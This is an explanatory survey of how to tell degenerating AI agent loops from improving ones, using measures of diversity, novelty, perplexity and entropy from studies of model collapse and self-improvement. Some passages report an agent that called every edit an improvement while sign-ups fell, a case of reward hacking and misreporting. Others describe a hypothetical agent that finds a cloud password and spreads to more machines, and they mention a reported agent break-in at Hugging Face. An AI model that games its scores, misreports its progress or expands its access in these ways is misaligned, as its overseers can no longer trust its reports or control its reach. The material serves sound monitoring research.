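# How to tell a degenerating AI agent loop from one that is gaining capability

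## What counts as degeneration, and what counts as a gain in capability?

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it read files or web pages, take a step such as running a command, see the result and take another step. The harness is the code around the model that manages its tools, memory, search and checks. In an agent loop, an AI system's outputs become inputs to its next step through its context (the text in front of the model), files, code or training data. One pass of the loop is called a cycle, or a generation when developers retrain the model on its own output.

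A well-known example is autoresearch, a 630-line script that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the pattern. An agent edits the code that trains a small model, runs it for a fixed number of minutes and checks the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it restores the old version. It then logs the result and starts again. After some days the log is long, but it may not show whether anything got better. Researchers have proposed several measurements that might show this, including the variety of the outputs, the model's own probabilities, repeated actions, success on tests, and the loop's use of resources.

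### Three runs of one loop

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a small web application so that more visitors would sign up. After each edit, a gate either deployed the new version or restored the previous one, and the next cycle began. A simulator on a network the agent could not reach counted the sign-ups from a fixed group of imaginary visitors. Only the gate varied, while the agent, its tools and its budget of six cycles stayed the same.

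In one run, the gate relied on the agent's own verdict. Sign-ups rose from 33 to 47, 95 and then 104 as the agent removed steps from the form and added a clear button. They then fell to 91 as it added customer praise, an extra input field and a testimonial, although the agent had reported six improvements over the run.

Other runs had a task with five written requirements, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. Once the page met all five, the agent kept polishing the wording, which could not change the count. The self-judging gate accepted these edits too, and half of the cycles it accepted brought no gain. On the sign-up task, a third arrangement deployed only edits that raised the simulator's count. Its best run reached 130.

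The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles of the sign-up task, under every gate, but sign-ups stayed flat or fell in 56 percent of them, so its own account would not have separated the good runs from the bad. This is a small pilot, with one agent model and three repetitions per gate, so the exact ranking of the gates may not hold. The simulator's scoring is also narrow, since it rewarded removing email verification, which a real company might regret.

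### Where a loop stores change

The web application improved in the third arrangement, but the agent that edited it may have been no better than when it started. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) bases its survey on this distinction. A better program is the result of a task, but the agent itself has improved only if it retains a change, reuses it in later work and demonstrably benefits from it.

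Zhou and colleagues sort such changes by whether they occur in assets such as memory, skills and context, in the architecture around the model, or in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) separates changes to the model from changes to everything around it, then sorts the second group by component, such as prompts, memory or tools. Zhou and colleagues' three categories are convenient for measurement because changes in each leave different traces.

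Context and memory are the easiest to change. *Prime Agent* (2026) stores useful computations as skills and corrected assumptions as notes, while the weights stay fixed and operators can roll back an entry. Changing the harness code is a deeper change. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes an outer loop that rewrites the code controlling how much history the model sees, when tests run and where failures go. Retraining changes the weights, which can affect every later decision, so a bad lesson is harder to trace or undo. Some systems combine these methods. *SIA* (2026) edits the harness until further edits stop helping, then updates the weights.

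| Where change is stored | What carries over | Measurements that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Context and memory | Notes, skills, history | Repeated actions; variety of proposals; later success with and without the stored material |
| Harness code | Tools, search, checks, control flow | Old and new harness compared with the same model and budget on unseen tasks; resource use |
| Model weights | The model's probabilities for every text | Perplexity and entropy on fixed inputs; performance on rare cases; success on unseen tasks |

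Drift in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, belongs mainly in the last row. A model with frozen weights always assigns the same probabilities to the same passage in the same context, however badly the agent built on it is doing. For retrained models, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists several signs of trouble: common words gain probability, entropy and the number of distinct word sequences fall, and performance on rare cases deteriorates early. Success on unseen tasks applies to all three places, but it shows which one caused a gain only if the experimenter holds the other two fixed.

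### Five outcomes

Degeneration is a lasting loss of useful output in a loop, through collapse, stagnation or reward hacking. A run can show more than one of these.

A loop collapses when its outputs narrow until rare or new content disappears and quality falls. Researchers use the word much more loosely. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers on the collapse of retrained models and found eight definitions, some based on average error and others on lost variety. When an image model's error doubled by the fifth round of retraining and then levelled off, one group called it collapse, while another cited the same result as evidence that collapse had not happened.

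Counting a loop as degenerating only if it both narrows and loses quality avoids some of this confusion, since a loop may narrow simply because it has found what works. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran loops modelled on autoresearch and saw the number of distinct kinds of edit fall by 50 to 70 percent over 500 iterations, which they call "algorithmic mode collapse". The edited systems still scored higher on independent tests at the end than at the start, so the results are good evidence of narrowing but not of a loss of quality.

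Stagnation is continued activity without verified improvement. It can be harmless, as when an agent keeps polishing a page that already meets its specification. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which a coding agent keeps working on a failing test without ever reconsidering the root cause.

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It requires no intent to cheat. He and colleagues ran a loop that tuned a small model on school mathematics. The score inside the loop rose by 11.7 percentage points, but only 38 percent of that gain appeared on other reasoning tests. The sign-up run in which the agent judged its own changes is better classed as reward hacking than as collapse, because its count of accepted improvements kept growing while sign-ups fell. Park and Choi also treat the agent's verdict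 as a score that can be hacked.

A capability gain is more verified success on tasks not used for selection, at an equal budget. Each condition rules out another explanation for a higher score. An agent with twice the attempts will solve more problems without being any better at them, and an agent selected for its score on certain problems will look good on those problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy of the old one under matched conditions. By that standard, even the run that reached 130 sign-ups doesn't show a capability gain, because nobody tested whether the agent would do better on the next website.

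Escalation is growth in what a loop can do, reach or control, whether or not its assigned task goes better.

### The vocabulary of measurement

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. He et al. sorted their agent's edits into categories, such as optimizer settings, and measured the entropy across them. On one task, entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) between iterations 30 and 300. That is equivalent to going from about six equally common kinds of edit to about three.

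Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the model's average negative log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of one. If a model gives each token that comes next a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. To compare generations of a model, researchers need to measure every version on the same fixed set of inputs, called an anchor set. Otherwise they could mistake a change in the texts for a change in the model.

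A held-out test uses material that played no part in training, tuning or selecting the system, like exam questions that never appeared in the exercises. A sealed test is stricter because the loop cannot read it, edit it or receive scores from it. He et al. kept two sets of tests apart for this reason. In one version of their loop, a gate used the first set every ten iterations and could undo recent edits. The agent never saw a score, but the set influenced which edits survived, so it no longer counted as held out. The second set was sealed because no component ever read it.

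An outside check is a verdict based on the state of the world or on a sealed test, not on the agent's own account. The sign-up simulator is an outside check, but it was not a sealed test for the agent whose gate used it, because that agent learned after every cycle whether its edit had passed.

Warning signals need two further measures, a false alarm rate and a lead time. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy runs or time windows in which a signal fires. If a monitor flags every run that goes ten cycles without improvement, and 8 of 100 healthy runs pause that long before their next gain, the rate is 8 percent. Lead time is the interval between a warning and the visible event it warns of. A flag at cycle 40 before a breakdown at cycle 55 gives a lead time of 15 cycles.

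### Task performance and reach

A single scale from "collapsing" to "improving" measures how well a loop does its assigned task but leaves out its reach, meaning the machines, accounts, money and permissions it can use. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) makes a related distinction. A system that writes code, allocates resources and schedules its own searches has gained a kind of autonomy, but it may not be getting better at anything.

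Task success and reach can each rise or fail to rise, which gives four combinations. The sign-up agent with the outside gate got better at its task but stayed inside the same container, so its reach did not grow. The self-judged agent got worse at its task in the same container. Task success and reach can also rise together. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) recounts how Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve found faster routines for multiplying matrices and better data-centre schedules, which went into the infrastructure that runs Google's AI. In the fourth combination, reach grows while task success stays flat. For example, an agent that cannot repair a failing test might find a cloud password while looking for a workaround, then start jobs on ten more machines. The break-in at the model-hosting company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has made this risk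 less hypothetical. On a single scale, this loop would sit near the failing end, although its operator has more reason to stop it than any of the other three.

### Whether decay limits escalation

If loops that feed on their own output usually decay, that decay would naturally limit a runaway agent. The agent would start to repeat itself, its errors would accumulate, and each generation would be a little worse at its task.

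There is good evidence for part of this. Zenil and colleagues point out that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor can at best become a copy of it, so imitation gives it no direction for improvement. In the Mirror Loop experiment, Chen and colleagues report, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside information, and informational change between rounds fell by 55 percent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from the wider record that self-improvement "consistently saturates" and that models' internal checks are fragile. Xie and Hu make the strongest claim, that collapse is inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data and recovery from it is nearly impossible.

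There is also reason to expect the opposite, because few working loops are closed. In Mirror Loop, a single verification step in the third round restored progress. Game-playing systems improve on games they generate themselves because the rules decide who won, and Zenil and colleagues make the same point about proof checkers and measured running time. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows mathematically that a model can train on only synthetic data without collapsing, provided the data come from stable sources. Schaeffer and colleagues object that many of the alarming results rely on the unrealistic assumption that developers discard all earlier data at every round. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that a loop with external measurements improved all three of its starting recipes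 with no human intervention during the search.

The two expectations mostly concern different loops, which is how Chen and colleagues reconcile them. Pure closed loops degrade, they argue, but practical systems don't need to run one. They say it is still unknown how little outside correction is enough. Park and Choi's results suggest it may be very little. When their outside gate returned only "accepted" or "rejected", without numbers, sign-ups averaged 110, compared with 113 with full feedback, though each average again came from three repetitions.

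This particularly weakens the argument that decay will limit escalation. An agent trying to extend its reach gets outside correction without anyone supplying it, because it can see whether a password works or a server responds. This is an inference, since the experiments measured task scores, not reach. Decay also limits harm only if it happens before the harm does. In the study by He and colleagues, the loops' ideas had been narrowing for a long time by iteration 300, but the systems they edited still did better on outside tests than at the start.

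## What does a loss of diversity or novelty show?

Experiments by He and colleagues showed that a fall in diversity isn't enough to tell whether a loop is degenerating. What the fall means depends partly on how diversity is measured, because the common measures can move in opposite directions on the same text.

### How the measures work

The simplest measure counts word sequences. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and

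distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

"The cat sat on the cat" contains five two-word sequences, four of them different, so its distinct-2 is 0.8. Distinct-2 falls as a text gets longer, because common phrases recur, so only texts of equal length are comparable. It also doesn't measure meaning. An agent that proposes to "lower the learning rate" and then to "reduce the step size" has made much the same suggestion twice, but the two phrases share no two-word sequence.

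Embeddings come closer to meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine distance between two texts is d(x, y) = 1 − cos(x, y), which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The diversity of n texts is then their mean pairwise distance:

D = the sum of d(x, y) over all pairs ÷ the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2

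If the outputs fall into categories with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, entropy gives an effective number of categories:

effective number = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Twenty equally common ideas have an effective number of 20. Three ideas with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of about 0.95 nats and an effective number of about 2.6, a little below the raw count because one idea dominates. The effective number depends on who sorts the ideas into categories and how fine the categories are. The Vendi Score avoids categories by computing an effective number from the similarities between texts. Twenty copies of one text score 1, and twenty texts with nothing in common score 20.

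These measures describe a batch of outputs. Novelty compares a new output with an archive of earlier ones, usually through its k nearest neighbours there:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × the sum of d(x, y) over the k nearest archived outputs y

A loop that repeats the same twenty ideas every day has high diversity each day but no novelty after the first. A loop can also keep producing new ideas without becoming more diverse. In *QD-Rec* (2026), a language model compared each new candidate with its nearest neighbours in an archive and admitted the candidates it judged new. The archive kept growing, but the mean pairwise distance between entries changed little after about 100 evaluations, probably because new entries filled gaps inside the region the archive already covered.

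Novelty can also be measured against an archive from outside the loop. He et al. compared their agent's proposals with 1.1 million research abstracts, and on one task the average similarity to the closest abstract rose from 0.60 to 0.72. The agent seems to have drifted towards familiar ideas, although this score agreed only moderately with human judgements of novelty.

### Models that hear only each other

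Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tested what happens when language models receive only one another's messages. They put three instances of a model into a conversation with no topic, task or reward. Each instance saw the recent messages and could retrieve older ones from a memory that held only the conversation. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each for 1,000 rounds and compared the text in blocks of ten rounds.

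The vocabulary grew throughout, but the meaning stayed near its starting point. The last 500 rounds averaged a cosine distance of 0.192 from the first ten. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved 0.140 further from their openings than the models' discussions did.

Distance from the start is an imperfect measure of narrowing, though, because a conversation that stays near its opening may never have been wider. The normalised Vendi Score, which measures narrowing more directly, fell by only 0.020 between the early and late phases, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.038. The experiment is therefore better evidence that these conversations explore little than that they narrow over time. It also can't show a loss of quality, since the models had nothing to succeed or fail at.

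Kong and colleagues then tried thirteen remedies, usually in three runs of 200 rounds for each model and setting. They changed the prompts, the personas, the length of replies and the memory. They also mixed models from different companies, tried versions with weaker safety training, varied the number of participants from one to ten and injected random noise every 30 rounds. No remedy reliably made a conversation move further from its starting point. A technique that cut the models' tendency to go along with one another by 58 percent didn't help either. A single model talking to itself showed the same early movement followed by levelling off, so conversation between agents can't be the only cause.

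Two of the remedies raised a measure of diversity for the wrong reason. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36-fold, but the distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02 and the distance between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. This is probably because text at this setting is close to random, and an embedding model produces similar embeddings for different pages of random words. The other remedy, reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for varied output, increased the distance between runs, but the transcripts showed that each run had degenerated into its own repetitive nonsense.

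Three runs per setting could easily miss a moderate improvement, so these failures don't prove that nothing works. The remedies were also limited because none of them let the models check anything against the world, unlike the verification step in Mirror Loop.

### Conversations that settle into a habit

A closed conversation may also drift towards the model's own manner of speaking, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for such attractors, which are states that a system tends to reach from many starting points. They had seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of the same model or a different one. They subtracted each topic's average from the embeddings, so that the remaining differences reflected the speaker more than the topic.

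When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started close together and then moved apart, with each model moving towards its own region. The pattern held when the experimenters replaced the "supporter" and "opposer" roles with neutral ones, and when they repeated selected debates with three random seeds.

Ko and Geiping's headline statistic is weaker evidence for the attractors than the repeated runs are. It divides the mean squared distance between a model's final messages and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final messages. They treat any value above 1 as separation, and their values run from 1.50 to 4.08. But by their formula, the value always exceeds 1 if the messages vary at all, and two models with identical averages and spreads would score 2. Half of the published values are below 2.

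When different models debated each other, their messages usually became more similar. Their final messages were on average 23.6 percent closer in the embedding space than when each model debated its own copy, with pairs ranging from 68 percent closer to 1.3 percent further apart. Claude Haiku moved about 27 percent of the way towards its partners' usual positions in that space, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4.1 nano, and Haiku's partners began commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does. In a loop with several models, falling diversity between agents may therefore mean that one model's style is spreading. It doesn't necessarily mean that the agents agree, since messages from xAI's Grok were close together in the embedding space even when the speakers held opposing views.

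Word counts can detect some attractors. Ko and Geiping cite Anthropic's observation that conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a tiny vocabulary. Detecting other attractors requires comparing each output with an archive of earlier outputs, not just the previous one. For example, a model that repeatedly paraphrases its own text can end up alternating between two versions, so that each output differs from the one before it but repeats an earlier one.

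### Moltbook and its human owners

Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where AI agents post, comment and vote, seemed to be a counterexample to these closed conversations. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that the average embedding of a day's posts soon became almost identical from one day to the next, while individual posts remained quite different. New phrases kept appearing and old ones kept disappearing. The similarity between a post and its ten nearest neighbours rose for about three days and then stopped rising.

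The stable average is weak evidence against convergence, because an average over tens of thousands of posts barely moves even if many individual agents change. The variety among posts is better evidence, but it covers only the platform's first few weeks.

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) used nearly five months of data to follow 30,076 regularly active agents as they aged. It measured the mean pairwise distance among each agent's own posts and comments in a week. This distance fell by about 0.013 a week over an agent's first four weeks. Older agents' writing was also less varied than younger agents' in the same week, so a change across the whole platform can't explain the decline. Reddit users showed no similar decline. In the longest-lived groups, the distance averaged 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users.

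Results for individual agents are much noisier. Of the agents with at least four weeks of data, 65 percent became less varied, but the trend was statistically significant for only 13 percent. Agents also became slightly more similar to one another, by about 0.0024 a week.

The two studies are compatible. Li and colleagues measured variety across the population, which can stay high even while each agent repeats itself more, if the agents have different owners and interests. Pooling the output of a thousand agents on one dashboard could therefore hide a decline in each of them. The studies also used different embedding models and periods, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

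Moltbook is also a poor test of closed loops, because people keep supplying it with material. Li and colleagues describe it as having no human users in the interaction loop, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) points out that the agents follow instructions from their human creators. It cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents and no mechanism for verifying that an agent was acting autonomously.

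Lai and colleagues asked some of these people what they did. One owner had started his agent on food affordability, noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff" and widened its brief to finance. In a survey of 53 owners, 94 percent had changed their agent's setup, whether or not its output was varied. Owners of the more varied agents were more likely to judge them by originality (69 percent against 39 percent). The respondents were a small group of volunteers, and the survey can't show that their efforts caused the variety. But since nearly all of them had changed their agent's setup, continuing variety on Moltbook is no evidence that agents would stay varied if left alone.

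### Convergence on a good answer

The clearest case of healthy narrowing comes from AIDE², a system in which one AI agent rewrites the code of another that does research. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two of the rewritten agents to improve the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting model, a task unlike any used to select them. Each agent ran three times independently, and all six runs produced the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods.

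| Agent | Mean gain in forecast skill | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.262 | 0.205 |
| Agent developed by human engineers | 0.404 | 0.193 |
| Rewritten agent, midway through the process | 0.798 | 0.003 |
| Rewritten agent, at the end | 0.793 | 0.005 |

The starting agent and the human-engineered agent each found a comparable solution in at most one of their three runs. Their results were much more varied because they usually failed to find one. A monitor that flagged agents whose independent runs became alike would have flagged the two best agents and passed the two worst. The experiment used one task and three runs per agent, so it can't show how common such cases are, but one case is enough to show that diversity alone is not a reliable measure of health.

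The rewritten agents searched broadly before reaching their common answer. The final version chose among five strategies for drafting solutions, using a rule that balanced strategies that had scored well against those it had seldom tried. Every five steps, it continued the best solution so far under a different strategy. On another held-out task, nearly all of the starting agent's solutions descended from a single draft. The better agent had more variety during its search but less in its final answers, so a diversity score also depends on which stage it measures.

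Operators sometimes want an agent's behavior to become less varied. One Moltbook owner told Lai and colleagues that he valued agents that did things as similarly as possible each time. For an agent that files invoices, a rise in diversity would be more worrying than a loss of it.

### Variety without progress

High diversity can be just as misleading. He et al. measured how much the text of accepted code edits differed. On one task, this measure stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 for 300 iterations while the range of ideas shrank, because the agent was changing different lines for the same few purposes. With Aider, a different editing tool, the text differed more (0.74), but the ideas narrowed about as much. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 barely helped, increasing the entropy of the kinds of edit after 300 iterations from 1.18 to 1.24 nats.

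Their experiments also give the best evidence that narrowing itself can do harm. In one version of the loop, they favoured neglected kinds of edit and rejected proposals that closely resembled any of the last 200 accepted ones, but provided no outside scores. The share of the loop's apparent gain that also appeared on sealed tests rose from 41 to 67 percent, averaged over four tasks. These changes affected only which ideas the loop tried, so the earlier narrowing probably caused part of the shortfall on the sealed tests.

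Another version had variety without good selection, and it achieved much less. It drew edits at random from a fixed collection that the model had produced at the start. On the school mathematics task, it appeared to gain 5.6 percentage points, and 74 percent of that gain carried over to other reasoning tests. Its real improvement was therefore about 4.1 points, compared with about 4.4 of the ordinary loop's 11.7. A larger share of the random version's gain was real, but it didn't find better systems.

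Average quality can also hide a loss of variety. On the website Picbreeder, people evolved pictures by choosing which ones to develop further. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates the site with vision-language model agents in place of people. One score measured how strongly each picture resembled something nameable. Agents could raise it by refining a few successful pictures and filling the archive with near-duplicates. Giving the agents more distinct personalities increased diversity but lowered this score.

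*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a similar case in a commercial recommendation system. The system's accuracy figures looked good while its suggestions became highly repetitive, and engineers confirmed the problem only after one or two weeks, when they computed the entropy of the output. This is one practitioner's account without published data, but it illustrates how a diversity measure can reveal a problem that an accuracy score misses.

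### Which comparison is informative

A diversity score is much easier to interpret after an outside check has separated the outputs that work from those that don't. Suppose an agent has made 40 attempts to repair a program, and the effective number of approaches has fallen from eight to two. If most of the recent attempts pass sealed tests, the agent has probably found what works. If they all fail, the drop can't be explained by the agent having found a good answer.

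Even then, the agent may not be stuck. A programmer who has located the faulty function will also stop trying elsewhere, and may fail several more times before fixing it. If failed attempts become less varied, that is a reason to inspect the run, and it is more serious if they keep failing in the same way. He and colleagues calculated the entropy of edit types from accepted edits only, so their curve can't show whether the rejected ideas lost variety sooner or to a greater degree.

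Independent runs help show whether a loop settled on an answer because the answer is good or because of chance events in that run. An operator can start several copies from the same state, prevent them from sharing memory, and compare their results and their verified scores.

| | High verified quality | Low verified quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | Probably a good answer, as on the weather task | A habit or blind spot that the runs share |
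| **Runs differ** | Several good answers | Noise, or a search that succeeds only by luck |

This takes several times as much compute as a single run, and copies of one model are likely to share its tendencies. Agreement between different models would be stronger evidence, if they can't influence one another as they did in the debates.

Diversity conditional on verified quality is the best of these comparisons to start with, because the others depend on it. Studying the failed attempts requires knowing which ones failed, and runs that agree may be correct or may share a mistake until someone checks the answers. An operator could count the distinct solutions that pass a sealed test and track the variety of the failures separately. No such test exists for open-ended work such as the Moltbook posts, so a fall in diversity there shows that the output has narrowed, but not whether anything useful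 has been lost.

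## What do drifts in perplexity and entropy show?

When a loop retrains its model, an operator can examine the model's probabilities as well as score its text for diversity and novelty. The probabilities may change before the text looks any different. Most of the evidence comes from recursive training, in which each generation of a model learns from text that the previous generation wrote.

### How retraining loses variety

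The mathematics is easiest to see without any language. Draw n numbers from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), fit a new bell curve to them, draw n numbers from the new curve, and repeat. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, chooses the curve that makes the sample most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The numbers lie a little closer to that mean than to the true one, so the estimate is slightly too small on average:

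expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99 percent of the variance on average. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37 percent remains.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes this bias but doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analysed the corrected version in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*. The variance eventually shrinks to zero in every run, even though its expected value stays constant. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but percentage falls outweigh equal percentage rises. For example, a 10 percent fall followed by a 10 percent rise leaves 99 percent of the original variance. At any given time, a few runs with a very large variance keep the average up.

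An average over runs can therefore be misleading. In the maximum-likelihood example, the average variance after 100 generations is 37 percent of its starting value, but the median run keeps only about 13 percent. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) proved in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that, in a similar case, the average squared error grows without limit while the chance that a run has almost no variance left approaches 1.

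Words disappear in a similar way, starting with the rare ones. If a word doesn't occur in one generation's sample, the next generation can't learn it. By Suresh and colleagues' formula, a word that occurred once in the original data has about a 16 percent chance of surviving ten generations, while a word that occurred 20 times has about a 97 percent chance. They conclude that forgetting through sampling alone is slow when samples are large.

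Language models have collapsed much faster in experiments, probably because of how they generate text. The programs that run these models often exclude the least likely words or favour the most likely ones, so the next model learns from text that is less varied than the previous model's probabilities would produce.

### The experiment on Wikipedia text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) made the problem widely known. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. They then had the model write a continuation for every passage in its training data, and trained the next generation on those continuations. They repeated this over successive generations in five separate runs.

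Without any of the original data, later generations' perplexity on the original test articles rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10 percent of the original data, the increase was minor. These models trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to score the text that later generations wrote. More and more passages had a low perplexity, meaning the first model could predict them easily. A growing number also had a very high perplexity and contained errors that the first model would almost never make. An average perplexity could hide these two changes because they push it in opposite directions.

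The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing words at random. This probably caused some of the narrowing, so a loop with random sampling might have decayed more slowly.

### Three quantities called perplexity

The Wikipedia experiment used two perplexities, and other studies use a third. The three measures differ in which model does the scoring and whose text it scores.

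| What the researcher measures | A rise could mean | A fall could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each new model on fixed human text | Lost knowledge, or specialisation in other work | Better prediction, or test text that leaked into training |
| One fixed model on each generation's output | Errors, new knowledge, or a private shorthand between agents | Generic and repetitive text, or a cleaner style |
| Each model on its own output | More varied or less certain text | Repetition, or justified confidence |

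Only the first quantity compares the new model with something outside the loop. The third is closely related to entropy. If a model samples from its full probability distribution, its average negative log-probability on its own output estimates its entropy per token. A model that always writes the same sentence with complete certainty has an entropy of 0 and a perplexity of 1 on that sentence, the lowest possible values.

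A small example shows why entropy and perplexity on human text can move together at first and then diverge. Suppose people complete a sentence with "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" 30 percent.

| Model's probability for "tea" | Entropy (nats) | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 4.01 |

Entropy falls at every step. Perplexity falls while the model is learning what people write, then rises as the model assigns less probability to "coffee". Between the second and third rows, entropy falls by almost half while perplexity rises by only 17 percent, so entropy could give an earlier warning. But entropy also falls between the first two rows, when the model is getting better.

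### What real data changes

Most recursive-training experiments discard the old data at every generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping everything. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or joined it. Error on test stories rose with every kind of model when the new data replaced the old. When the data accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so "real" data here means data from outside the loop, not human writing.)

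The accumulating loop also had more data to train on, which might have explained its success. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave the replacing loop an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset. Its models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data must have helped.

They also analyzed simple linear models mathematically. If each generation replaces the old data with the same amount of synthetic data, it adds a constant amount of error, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If each generation replaces the old data but the amount of synthetic data grows in proportion to the generation number i, generation i adds error proportional to 1/i, and the total grows slowly but without limit. If all the data accumulate, generation i adds error proportional to 1/i², and the total never exceeds a fixed bound.

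Xu and colleagues reached a matching result by a different method. They found that a loop can avoid collapse without any real data if its sample size grows faster than linearly with the generation number. In their simplest example, doubling the sample every generation keeps the final error at no more than twice that of a model trained only on the real data. But doubling soon becomes impractical, since the tenth doubling requires about a thousand times the original sample.

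Accumulation doesn't always preserve variety. In a model that generated pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and the pictures lost details such as glasses while keeping broad differences. The survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) includes *Strong model collapse*, which shows that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' findings, because a model can stop improving without getting worse.

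Perplexity on a fixed test can also rank loops in the wrong order at first. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of data among 1, 2, 4 or 16 models. After each round, they pooled the models' output and divided it again for the next. The single model started with the best perplexity but deteriorated quickly over ten rounds. The group of 16 started with relatively poor perplexity, because each model saw only a sixteenth of the data, and then improved. Adding 10 percent original text at each round reduced the damage, but the number of models had a larger effect.

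### An entropy alarm and its lead time

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) claims that entropy is an earlier warning sign of damage than perplexity. He trained a small language model recursively on TinyStories, in five runs with different random seeds. After each generation, he averaged the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed anchor set of 2,000 prompts.

The warning came when this entropy fell below half its starting value. In unclear cases, Zhang also considered how far the model's internal representations had moved between generations. He dated visible collapse to the generation when perplexity exceeded five times its previous minimum and never recovered. Zhang reports that the warning came before visible collapse in all five runs, by a median of two generations. The median was generation 4 for the warning and generation 6 for visible collapse.

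The reported median lead of warning over collapse may be right, but the spread makes it doubtful that the warning came first in every run. The middle half of the warnings fell between generations 4 and 6, while the middle half of the collapses fell at generation 6. With only five runs, an upper quartile of 6 means at least one warning came at generation 6 or later, when nearly all the runs had already collapsed.

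The timing may also reflect how Zhang phased out the original data. The planned share of synthetic text rose from 25 percent in generation 1 to 100 percent in generation 4, which was also the median generation in which the warning appeared. The experiment can't show how early the entropy warning would appear in a loop where the mixture stays constant.

Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text. One loop ran without correction, one always included 10 percent real text, and a third reduced its share of synthetic text whenever entropy fell. The table lists entropy first, then perplexity on validation text.

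| Generation | No correction | 10 percent real text | Regulated by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 | 3.48 / 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 / 25.7 | 2.15 / 27.8 | 3.07 / 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 / 23.0 | 1.69 / 32.9 | 2.80 / 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12 / 25.2 | 1.71 / 34.0 | 2.63 / 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25 / 50.1 | 1.79 / 33.8 | 2.51 / 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87 / 130.0 | 1.98 / 31.9 | 2.55 / 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78 / 208.0 | 2.21 / 29.7 | 2.46 / 21.0 |

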